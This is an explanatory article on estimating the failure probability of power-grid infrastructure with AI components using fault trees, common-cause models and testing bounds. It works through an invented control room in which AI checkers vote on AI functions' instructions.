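# Estimating the failure probability of infrastructure that contains many AI components

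## Fault trees, risk assessment and AI components in infrastructure

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the ways a system can fail and estimating the likelihood and consequences of each. Engineers developed it for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors, whose worst failures are too rare to estimate their probability by counting them. The parts of these systems, such as valves, relays and human operators, fail often enough that records exist, and an analyst combines those records into an estimate for the whole system.

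Operators of power grids and other infrastructure are now installing AI components, meaning parts that learned their behaviour from data. These range from demand forecasters to language-model agents. An operator who must estimate how likely the whole system is to fail then has to assign failure probabilities to components with no failure history.

Most of the AI uses that the trade press documented in 2026 are removed from direct control of the grid. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* notes that the utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google on forecasting. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, adds the inspection of facilities and the modelling of outages. In Texas, the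 grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on machine learning for planning new grid connections, reports Rod Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*. The US Department of Energy is funding tools closer to direct control, which would manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, though funding does not mean that the tools have been deployed. How close a tool is to direct control matters to any estimate of failure probability, because a bad demand forecast does harm only if the people and machines downstream fail to correct it, whereas bad advice to an operator during an emergency may have little besides that operator's attention to stop it from affecting the grid.

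New York's Public Service Commission will require utilities to report on their AI use twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The regulators think this use creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Robert Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). The utilities' reports could eventually provide failure counts, if utilities can recognise AI failures. An expert who spoke to Wilden doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. This is only one person's judgement, but if it is right, an AI error that contributes to an outage may be recorded as an operator's mistake or an equipment fault, or not recorded at all.

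### Gates, trees and cut sets

Ericson (1999) credits fault trees to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories, who developed the technique for the US Air Force from about 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Boeing, which then applied the technique to Minuteman, dates the idea to 1962.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event, the top event, back through logic gates to basic events, the component failures at which the analyst stops. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any one of its inputs has failed, which engineers can call a disjunctive failure. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs have failed. It represents redundancy, where several components do one task so that the system survives if some fail. A voting gate, as Ruijters and Stoelinga define it in *Fault Tree Analysis*, passes a failure upward if at least k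 of its N inputs have failed. Their example is a computer that can lose one of its three memory units but not two, so its memory has a 2-of-3 gate.

The arithmetic is short. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the general rules for two events A and B:

- AND: Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A)
- OR: Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B)

"B given A" means the chance of B once A has happened. If the two events are independent, A doesn't change the chance of B, so the AND rule simplifies to Pr(A) × Pr(B). The OR rule then becomes 1 − (1 − Pr(A)) × (1 − Pr(B)), which is one minus the chance that neither happens. Nearly every simple fault-tree calculation uses these simplified forms.

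The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) illustrates the gates with the loss of electric power to a reactor's emergency systems. These systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch the alternating current on. They lose power if either fails, so an OR gate joins the two failures. If each has a probability of 0.001, the probability of losing power is very nearly 0.002. Alternating current can come from the outside grid or the station's own diesel generators, and it is lost only if both sources fail, so an AND gate joins those failures. The analysts continued down each branch until they reached failures for which statistics existed.

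The study used event trees to combine the systems. An event tree is a diagram that follows an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. In the study's simplified example, a large cooling pipe breaks and there are four safeguards: electric power, emergency core cooling, the removal of radioactivity, and the containment. Since each can succeed or fail, there would be 2⁴ = 16 sequences. But the other three cannot work without power, so the analysts removed the branches that follow a power failure, which cut the number of sequences by about half. The fault trees then supplied the probability of failure at each branching point. If the events are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities along its path. However, NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) stresses that,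 in general, each probability is conditional on the events earlier in the sequence.

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) calls the 1975 study the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study, which took three years and about 70 person-years of work. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says his novel approach relied on more powerful computers, fault trees and a growing body of operating data. The team estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Commercial reactors of the kind under study had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which was too little experience to produce or refute that figure by counting accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary but kept the method.

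Once a tree exists, the analyst reduces it to its minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that are just enough to cause the top event. Jahanian works through an industrial safety system with two routes for detecting a hazard and two identical valves for containing it. The system fails if both routes fail or if both valves fail, and the tree reduces to seven pairs of basic events. Multiplying the probabilities within each pair and combining the seven results gives a chance of about 4.5 in 100,000 that the system is unavailable when it is needed. Failure of both valves accounts for 4.3 of the 4.5.

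An engineer can use a ranking of this kind to decide where to spend money even when the absolute figure is inaccurate, as long as errors in the inputs do not reverse the order. Here the ranking also reveals the weakest step in the calculation. The dominant pair consists of two identical valves, and the calculation multiplied their failure probabilities as if they failed independently. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat cut sets of identical components as a warning sign, because a single manufacturing defect could disable every component at once.

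### Where failure rates come from

Analysts normally estimate a failure rate by counting failures over a known period of use. If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. The assumption of a constant rate holds if testing has already weeded out the early failures and wear has not set in. Some components, such as a relief valve that must lift when the pressure rises, act only when needed, so an hourly rate is not useful for them. Analysts instead use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the component fails on any one occasion when it is needed. Human errors usually go into a fault tree in the same form.

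Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the sources of such data. Operating data on the component itself come first, followed by operating data on a component of similar design, life tests of the component, life tests of a similar one, data from the supplier, and finally specialised databases and standard reliability handbooks. A rate should also fit the application and environment, so a good record in one place does not automatically apply in another.

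The analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could seldom use the best of these sources. A few hundred reactor-years were too few to estimate most component failure rates, so they used rates from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants, where similar equipment works under similar conditions. They raised the rates for parts that would have to survive radiation and hot steam, after consulting reliability specialists. They gave most rates an uncertainty range spanning a factor of 10 or 100, and in a few cases 1,000. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges, to find the resulting range for the system. The study concluded that the system estimates were accurate enough to be useful despite the wide input ranges.

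Analysts use judgement to fill the remaining gaps in the data. A sample of Space Shuttle data in the NASA handbook records no failures and no exposure for a burst disc, a part designed to rupture under excess pressure. The sample still lists a failure rate of 2.55 in 100,000 for the disc, with an uncertainty factor of 15 around the central value. According to the handbook, the rates in the sample came from historical data and experts.

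Engineers in the earlier cases also lacked a failure history, but they could draw on experience with similar components. A valve in a reactor resembles a valve in a refinery closely enough for experience with one to inform an estimate for the other. Similarity is much harder to judge for an AI component. A supplier may retrain the model, and last year's record then arguably belongs to a different component. Another utility may also use the same model with different weather, customers and equipment. An analyst can still enter a number and a wide range, as the Shuttle analysts did for the burst disc, but has less reason to believe that the range contains the true value.

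### A control room with 20 AI functions

This example and its numbers are invented. A grid control room uses 20 AI functions, each with a 0.5% chance per month of issuing a wrong instruction. Three AI checkers vote on each instruction before it takes effect. Each checker misses an error 5% of the time, and a wrong instruction gets through if two or more checkers miss it. The top event is that the grid carries out a wrong instruction. Suppose, to begin with, that all 23 components fail independently.

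The tree has an AND gate at the top with two branches. One is an OR gate with 20 inputs, which is true if at least one function goes wrong. The other is a 2-of-3 voting gate for the checkers.

For the OR gate, it is easiest to first calculate the probability of no wrong instructions. A single function gets through the month without one with probability 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, and all 20 do so with probability 0.995²⁰ = 0.9046. The probability of at least one wrong instruction is therefore 1 − 0.9046 = 0.0954, or about 9.5%. Adding the 20 rates would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts a month with two wrong instructions twice.

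For the voting gate there are four possible outcomes when a wrong instruction reaches the checkers:

| Checkers that miss the error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95³ | 0.857375 |
| One | 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² | 0.135375 |
| Two | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 | 0.007125 |
| Three | 0.05³ | 0.000125 |

The factor of 3 appears because any of the three checkers can be the one that differs from the other two. The wrong instruction gets through in the last two cases, so the voting gate fails with probability 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or 0.725%.

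The AND gate multiplies the probabilities of the two branches, giving 0.0954 × 0.00725 = 0.00069, or about 0.07% a month. For one control room, the event would occur in about one month in 1,450, or once in 120 years. Across a hundred such rooms, it would occur roughly every 14 months. The calculation treats each month as one demand on the checkers, so a single vote covers both functions if two go wrong in the same month. This simplification has little effect on the result, since two or more functions go wrong in fewer than one month in 200.

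Adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets gives nearly the same answer. Each cut set consists of one function and two checkers. With 20 functions and three possible pairs of checkers, there are 60 cut sets, each with a probability of 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0000125. Their sum is 0.00075, or 0.075%. This exceeds the exact figure because the cut sets overlap, but analysts of large trees commonly accept the small overestimate because the calculation is much easier.

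Most of the apparent safety comes from the voting. With one checker instead of three, the probability of the top event would be 0.0954 × 0.05, or 0.48% a month, about seven times as high.

### What the estimate leaves open

The 0.07% estimate depends on unknown rates, and it is more sensitive to the checkers' miss rate than to the functions' error rate. If each function went wrong 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, the probability of the top event would roughly double, to 0.13%. If each checker missed 10% of errors instead of 5%, the voting gate would fail 2.8% of the time and the probability of the top event would rise to 0.27%, almost four times the original estimate. The miss rate has a larger effect because the system fails only when two checkers miss the same error, so the rate is squared in the calculation. An operator therefore needs to know the checkers' rate more accurately than the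 functions' rate, but regulators have said that no method yet quantifies the failure probability of an AI component.

Even with better rates, shared causes would remain a difficulty. Multiplying 5% by 5% is correct only if one checker's miss doesn't change the odds that the others miss. In a common-cause failure, two or more components fail for the same reason. Bartel's example is two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. If one supplier built all three checkers on the same model, an instruction that misleads one may well mislead the others, and in the extreme case three checkers would catch no more than one would.

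A fault tree handles a shared component well if the analyst has included it. In the computer that Ruijters and Stoelinga describe, one power supply feeds both redundant processing units. The power supply appears under both branches, and the cut sets show that its failure alone stops the computer. Shared training data are harder to include, because nothing breaks at a particular moment and the weakness the AI components share may go unnoticed until some input triggers it.

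In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. The contractor's estimates ranged from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁸ per year. According to Bartel, the commission recognised that these figures were impossibly optimistic and attributed much of the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

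The tree may also omit failure paths. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded in 1975 that there was no way to prove a complex tree complete, but argued that a systematic search made an important omission unlikely. A large release of radioactivity from a reactor requires the fuel to melt, and the physics of melting limits the possible causes, so this argument is stronger for reactors than for systems without such a bottleneck. Even for reactors, the search took time to mature. In 1953 the statistics director of General Electric's operation at Hanford, which ran reactors that made plutonium for weapons, proposed to break a reactor disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes and combine their probabilities. Bartel reports that eight months later the company realised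 it could not obtain realistic figures, partly because it had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure. It kept collecting failure probabilities for components and systems, hoping to build a comprehensive model, and its staff admitted only in 1964 that the effort had not succeeded.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical PRA fits AI poorly because it assumes that analysts can broadly identify the failure modes in advance, whereas a language model in an open-ended environment can fail in ways that hide the error in its output. They focus on catastrophic misuse or loss of control of the most advanced general-purpose systems, so their objection applies less to a demand forecaster, whose output is a number. An analyst can list most of what may be wrong with that number (too high, too low, late or missing), but can't make such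 a list for an agent that can write its own commands.

The invented control room has gaps of this kind. Its tree has no branch for a fault in the vote-counting software or for an instruction that reaches the grid without passing through the checkers. If the probability of such an instruction is 0.1% a month, adding the branch through an OR gate at the top of the tree raises the estimate from 0.07% to about 0.17%. The missing branch would then contribute more than all 60 original cut sets combined.

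## The mathematics of failures that share a cause

The estimate of 0.07% a month for the invented control room assumes all 23 components fail independently. AI components that share a model, training data or a supplier are more likely to show positive dependence, which means the failure of one raises the chance that the others fail. Positive dependence can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on which gate joins the components.

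### Opposite effects at the two gates

Suppose two components fail with probabilities a and b. Let c be the amount by which the chance that both fail exceeds the product ab. Statisticians call c the covariance of the two failures, and it is zero if they are independent. Then:

- AND gate: Pr(both fail) = ab + c
- OR gate: Pr(at least one fails) = a + b − ab − c

The covariance term has opposite signs in the failure probabilities of the two kinds of system. If a system needs every component to work, failures that coincide make it more reliable, because the same number of component failures is spread over fewer months. They make a redundant system less reliable, because the backup tends to fail when the main component does.

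Both effects appear in an experiment by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. Two agents running the same language model worked on 6,000 computer-generated retail and financial tasks, with the first handing its work to the second. The first agent failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have succeeded on 38.1% of the tasks and both would have failed on 14.6%. The actual figures were 59.7% and 36.3% respectively. Each is about 22 percentage points higher than expected, and this difference is the covariance. Part of it may come from the handoff, since poor work by the first agent gives the second a bad start. However, the paper also reports strong dependence in arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work.

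An analyst who doesn't know how the components' failures depend on each other can still bound the probability that at least one component fails. It is at least the largest individual failure probability and at most the sum of them all, or 100% if the sum is larger. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the equivalent bounds, due to the mathematicians Fréchet and Hoeffding, for the probability that every component succeeds, and note that tightening them requires more information.

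For the 20 AI functions, each with a 0.5% chance per month of a wrong instruction, the chance that at least one goes wrong in a given month is between 0.5% and 10%. The lower bound applies if all 20 always go wrong in the same months, and the upper bound if no two ever do. Assuming independence gives 9.5%, which is close to the upper bound. Ignoring positive dependence among the functions is therefore conservative, and overstates the risk by a factor of 19 at most.

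The bounds for the three checkers are less comforting. If each checker misses 5 of every 100 wrong instructions, the three make 15 misses in total. A vote fails only when at least two checkers miss the same instruction, so the vote fails on between 0% and 7.5% of wrong instructions. At the upper end it performs worse than a single checker, because every missed instruction is missed by exactly two checkers, who outvote the third. Multiplying the upper bounds for the two branches gives a top event probability of at most 0.75% a month, about ten times the estimate that assumes independence. This limit holds only if the 5% miss rate applies to the wrong instructions that the functions actually produce.

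### The beta-factor model

A range from 0% to 0.75% is too wide to help an operator choose between designs, so engineers usually assume a particular form of dependence. The most common choice is the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) credits to Fleming. The model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems.

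The model divides each component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β, the beta factor, comes from shared causes that defeat the whole redundant group at once. The rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. The shared part therefore has probability βQ, and the independent part has probability q = (1 − β)Q. A 2-of-3 vote fails if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not occur and at least two components fail separately:

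Pr(vote fails) = βQ + (1 − βQ) × (3q² − 2q³)

The expression 3q² − 2q³ is the chance that two or three out of three independent components fail. With Q = 5% and β = 0.2, the shared part is 1% and the independent part is 4%. Two or more separate misses then have a probability of 0.47%, and the vote fails 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0047 = 0.0146 of the time, or about 1.5%. The same calculation for other values of beta gives:

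| Beta | Shared cause | Vote fails | Top event per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.26% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.48% |

In the last row, the three checkers together are no more reliable than one. Even at a beta of 0.2, shared causes account for about two-thirds of the failed votes. Adding more checkers would not prevent those failures, so even with a hundred checkers the vote would still fail 1% of the time.

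Shared causes matter even more when the components are more reliable, because the independent term shrinks with the square of Q, while the shared term shrinks only in proportion to Q. If each checker missed one error in 1,000 and the misses were independent, about three votes per million would fail. A beta of 0.1 would raise that to about 102 per million, 34 times as many. The same beta raises the failure rate of the original, less reliable checkers by only half.

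The beta factor as used here covers causes shared among the checkers, but the checkers may also share a weakness with the functions they check. Suppose one company built all 23 components on the same base model. The 5% miss rate came from tests with many kinds of errors, but the functions make errors characteristic of the base model, and the checkers miss half of these because they have the same weaknesses. The majority vote then also misses half, whether the three checkers all miss the same half or each misses a random half, because at a 50% miss rate a majority vote is no better or worse than a single checker.

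The top event now has a probability of 0.0954 × 0.5, or about 4.8% a month. That is roughly 70 times the original estimate, or one wrong action every 21 months instead of every 120 years. It is also far above the 0.75% limit, because the 5% miss rate was wrong for these inputs. If only half of the functions' errors were characteristic of the base model and the rest ordinary, the top event would still have a probability of about 2.4% a month. No plausible beta within the group of checkers has as large an effect. An operator would learn more from testing the checkers on the functions' own mistakes than from estimating beta more precisely.

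### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Measuring how often each pair of checkers fails together is sufficient for a system with two checkers, but not for one with three or more. Suppose tests of three checkers show that each misses 5% of wrong instructions and that any two of them both miss 1%. If all the joint misses involve all three checkers, the majority vote fails 1% of the time. If they always involve exactly two, each of the three pairs contributes its own 1%, and the vote fails 3% of the time. The individual rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, so an operator cannot use them to determine how often all three checkers miss together.

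The gap widens in larger groups. Lagos and Ávila calibrated six failure models so that any pair of components had the same beta factor, then calculated how many components fail together, on average, at the first failure in a system of 30. With a pairwise beta of 50%, the average ranged from 1.94 to 15.0. The lowest average came from a model in which shocks are rare but disable every component. Out of 31 failure events in that model, on average 30 disable a single component and one disables all 30. The highest average came from a model in which every failure is caused by a shock that hits each component with a probability of one half, so about 15 fail each time. A system that can survive the loss of ten components would usually get through the first failure in the low-average model but almost never in the high-average one. With a pairwise beta of 5%, which Lagos and Ávila call realistic, the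 average ranged only from 1.05 to 1.91.

Analysts often estimate the missing joint probabilities by fitting a standard statistical model to the pairwise data. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by simulating two systems of three components with the same pairwise success rates, in which each component succeeded 60% of the time. All three components succeeded together 39.2% of the time in the first system and 33.0% in the second. Their figures imply that a majority would fail 38.9% of the time in the first system but 26.5% in the second, even though all three components succeed together less often in the second.

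Bhardwaj and colleagues then fitted the standard model, which was right for the first system and wrong for the second, and calculated a lower bound on reliability that should have been valid in 95% of trials. For the first system, it was valid in 94% to 96%. For the second, it was valid in 36% of trials with 250 observations each and in only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the range around the wrong value. An analyst with only pairwise data could not have detected that the model was wrong. The researchers deliberately built the second system to be as unfavourable as the pairwise data allowed, so the result doesn't show how often real AI systems depart this far from the standard model.

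One way to bound a system's reliability is to run its components on the same tasks, record how often pairs and larger groups succeed together, and compute the lowest reliability consistent with all the measurements. In a test of four agents using the same model on 717 tasks, individual and pairwise data guaranteed only that all four agents succeed together at least 24.6% of the time. Adding data on groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%, compared with an observed rate of 53.3%. The method assumes no particular form of dependence between the components, but it does assume that future tasks will resemble the tested ones.

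### Inputs of unequal difficulty

Components can fail together even if they have no part, supplier or programmer in common. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a program that fails on a particular input will in principle fail on it every time. The randomness in its failures comes from the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the system meets in actual use. Two programs that receive the same inputs therefore share a source of randomness, even if their programmers worked separately.

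Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, turned this into a theorem. They doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe programs whose chance of a shared error varies with the input. Instead they imagined all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose program would fail on input x. An input with a high θ is one that many programmers get wrong. If an operator picks two programs at random from this population, each fails on input x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives:

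Pr(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction under independence. The variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is the excess over that prediction. Because variance can't be negative, independently written programs in this model fail together, on average, at least as often as independence predicts. They match the prediction only if every input that occurs is equally difficult.

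Suppose that in the control room, 90% of wrong instructions are easy to catch, and any checker misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard, and any checker misses 41%. The average miss rate is still 5%. Two checkers both miss an instruction with probability 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169, almost seven times the 0.0025 expected if their misses were independent. Once one checker has missed an instruction, the chance that the next one misses it too rises from 5% to 34%, because the first miss is evidence that the instruction was hard. The 2-of-3 vote fails 3.7% of the time instead of 0.7%, which is only slightly better than the 5% miss rate of a single checker.

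Majority voting makes failure more likely on inputs that more than half of programmers would get wrong. When θ is 60%, a single program fails 60% of the time, a majority vote of three programs fails 65% of the time, and a vote of five fails 68% of the time. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure probability approaches the share of inputs on which most programmers fail, and adding more versions cannot lower it further.

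Eckhardt and Lee's formula is an average over programs that someone might have written, so a particular pair may fail together more or less often than it predicts. Experiments have found that independently written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For AI checkers, the formula may underestimate joint failures because it assumes that each version is a separate random draw from the population, whereas three copies of one base model are closer to a single draw used three times.

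Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, that developers need not draw all their versions from the same population. If they use deliberately different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

Pr(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

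Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for hardware, where components that operate in varying conditions do worse than independence predicts unless their designs differ enough. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* makes the important distinction between letting teams choose how they work and having a higher design authority require them to work differently.

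Suppose each checker in the control room uses a different method and has its own 10% of hard instructions, with no overlap. Each still misses 41% of its hard instructions, 1% of the rest and 5% overall. The vote now fails 0.27% of the time, compared with 0.7% under independence and 3.7% when the same instructions are hard for all three. The benefit comes entirely from the hard cases being different, which is difficult to verify in advance. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for the best combination of methods in a 2-of-3 system.

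Differences between components that look substantial may not make their failures less dependent. In 1990, four mathematics packages from different companies, written in different programming languages, produced the same incorrect results, according to *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Bhardwaj and colleagues found that replacing one agent's model with a different model reduced the dependence, but that choosing the new model from another vendor made no consistent further difference.

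### Common-cause events and Bayesian networks

An analyst can add a shared cause to a fault tree as another basic event. In the control room, an OR gate would combine the event "a shared weakness defeats all three checkers" with the output of the voting gate. With a beta of 0.2, this event has a probability of 1%. It creates 20 new minimal cut sets, each consisting of one function and the shared weakness, which together contribute 20 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.1% a month. The 60 original cut sets now contribute 0.048%, because the checkers' independent miss rate has fallen to 4%. The cut sets therefore show that the shared weakness is the main target for improvement.

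The calculation becomes difficult with many components because the number of possible shared causes grows quickly. Three checkers need four shared-cause events, one for each pair and one for all three. Twenty components would need more than a million if the analyst included every possible group. Shorthill and colleagues, who work mainly at Idaho National Laboratory, limit the number by defining groups according to what the components share. In one of their examples, reactor software with one common input, two functions and two designs has nine groups. A component then has five basic events, one for independent failure and four for shared failures. The researchers also suggest that experts remove unlikely groups.

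A Bayesian network represents the same dependence as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its direct causes can take. In the example with easy and hard instructions, an item called "difficulty" would have arrows to all three checkers. Their tables would contain the miss rates of 1% for easy instructions and 41% for hard ones, and the checkers would be independent once the difficulty was known. The network gives the same 3.7% failure rate for the vote. It can also be used to infer causes from effects. If one checker is known to have missed an error, the probability that the instruction was hard rises from 10% to 82%.

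A Bayesian network is often a more natural description of AI components than a fault tree. Shared training data usually make all the components somewhat worse on certain inputs, which a table of conditional probabilities can express directly. The beta-factor model instead assumes that a shared cause disables every component outright. An analyst can get the same answer as the network by solving a fault tree once for easy instructions and once for hard ones and then averaging the results, but this becomes laborious when there are several such conditions. The network can require large tables, since an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs one with 1,024 rows. With either method, the analyst has to get the probabilities from elsewhere, and components will be treated as independent if the analyst leaves out the cause that links them.

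### Adding probabilities that are not small

The rare-event approximation, which adds the probabilities of the cut sets, worked for the control room because the functions seldom fail. But if 20 components each fail 5% of the time, the sum is 100%, implying that a failure is certain. If the components fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The sum is so far off because at these rates two or more components often fail on the same occasion. If the analyst does not know how the failures depend on one another, the true probability could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

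The approximation becomes unreliable once basic events have probabilities above about 1%, according to Epstein and Rauzy in *Can We Trust PSA?* (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA). In their example, a system fails if three of its six components fail, and each component has a 10% chance of failing. Adding the probabilities of the 20 cut sets gives 2%, but the exact figure is 1.585%. The AI agents in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues had much higher failure rates. For a 2-of-3 vote among agents that each fail 39% of the time, adding the cut set probabilities gives 45.6%, while the exact figure under independence is 33.8%.

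Overestimating failure probabilities can distort a comparison between two designs if it inflates one result more than the other. Analysts also save computing time by dropping cut sets below some probability, which underestimates the risk. Epstein and Rauzy describe a case in which an analyst keeps 1,000 cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each and drops a million that are 100 times less likely. Together, the dropped cut sets carry ten times as much risk as the ones kept. When Epstein and Rauzy recalculated the 181 accident sequences of a nuclear model by an exact method, they found that the usual approximations had given wrong results for a significant proportion, though they cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from one model. Exact calculation removes this source of error for any tree small enough to allow it, which makes approximation error the easiest problem in this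 section to fix.

### Where beta values come from

For conventional equipment, analysts estimate beta from databases of past events in which redundant components failed together. Well-designed redundant equipment typically has a beta between 1% and 10%, according to Lagos and Ávila, and higher values occur when components share their environment, design or maintenance. Checkers built on one base model share almost all of their design, so there is little reason to expect their beta to fall within that range.

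These databases have weaknesses even for the equipment they cover. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as sparse, open to different interpretations and slow to reflect new equipment or better maintenance. It uses the term "zero-data problem" for reactor designs with little or no operating history. In its example of two emergency diesel generators, the industry figure for the share of failure events that disable both is 0.0138, and the historical database used contained 52 generator failures in total.

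Bui and colleagues tried to supplement the records by simulating a brass coupling in the generators' oil system over 40 years, including crack growth and the chance of imperfect repairs. The simulated share of double failures was about 0.0023. Since the coupling accounted for only one of the 52 recorded failures, including this result lowered the overall figure by 1.6%, to 0.0136. The simulation was possible because there are tested laws for how cracks grow in metal. No comparable law relates the amount of training data two AI components share to how often they will make the same mistake.

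Reactor software also has few recorded failures, so Shorthill and colleagues use a scoring system instead. Analysts grade seven defences against common-cause failure, including testing, safety culture and the use of different inputs, from A (weak) to E (strong). The grades convert into points, and the total determines the fraction of failures that the whole group shares, which plays the same role as beta. This fraction ranges from 76% if every grade is A to 0.08% if every grade is E. Moving one defence by a single grade changes its contribution by a factor of about 5.6. For the three checkers in the control room, the vote would fail between 0.7% and 3.8% of the time, depending on the grades. These scores let analysts compare designs consistently, but the probabilities depend on judgement about how much each defence is worth.

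Operators of AI components could gather the missing evidence by testing the components together and counting joint failures. These counts would apply only for a limited time. Bhardwaj and colleagues restrict their reliability guarantees to the task mix, model versions and component arrangement that they tested.

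## What testing can establish about an unknown failure rate

An operator with no failure history for an AI component can create one by testing it. Even the best possible result, a long run without failures, gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The bound from failure-free tests

Suppose a component fails with an unknown probability p on each demand, and that the outcome of one demand has no effect on the next. The component then gets through n demands without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. Statisticians set the 95% upper limit at the value of p for which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

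(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The same formula gives the number of failure-free tests that a target requires:

| Target failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands |
| 1 in 100,000 demands | about 300,000 demands |
| 1 per billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

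Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies side by side would shorten the test to 342 years.

A component worse than the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. Passing does not by itself establish a 95% chance that the component is better than the limit, because that chance also depends on what the analyst knew beforehand. A component that meets the target can also easily fail the test. To have a 90% chance of getting through 2,995 demands without a failure, it needs a true failure probability of about 1 in 28,000, which is 28 times better than the target. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 4,700 tests instead of 2,995. If engineers change the component in response to the failure, the count, strictly speaking, starts again from zero.

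Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than setting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take 10 million runs. Some of the language models they tested had no failures on certain tasks in a million runs, and they report an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate in these cases. This limit is 5.3/n instead of 3/n, where n is the number of runs, because they use a stricter 99% interval.

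In the invented control room, supporting the assumed error rate of 0.5% a month for each AI function would take 598 function-months without an error. The 20 functions could accumulate these in 30 months if they all had the same error rate. Testing the room as a whole would take much longer, because supporting the estimated top event probability of 0.07% a month would require about 4,300 failure-free months, or 360 years in one room. The operator can avoid this test by using a fault tree, which relies on tests of the parts and assumptions about how their failures combine.

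### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low rates

The target of one failure per billion hours comes from aviation, where authorities apply it to failures that could destroy an aircraft. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not show that software meets this target.

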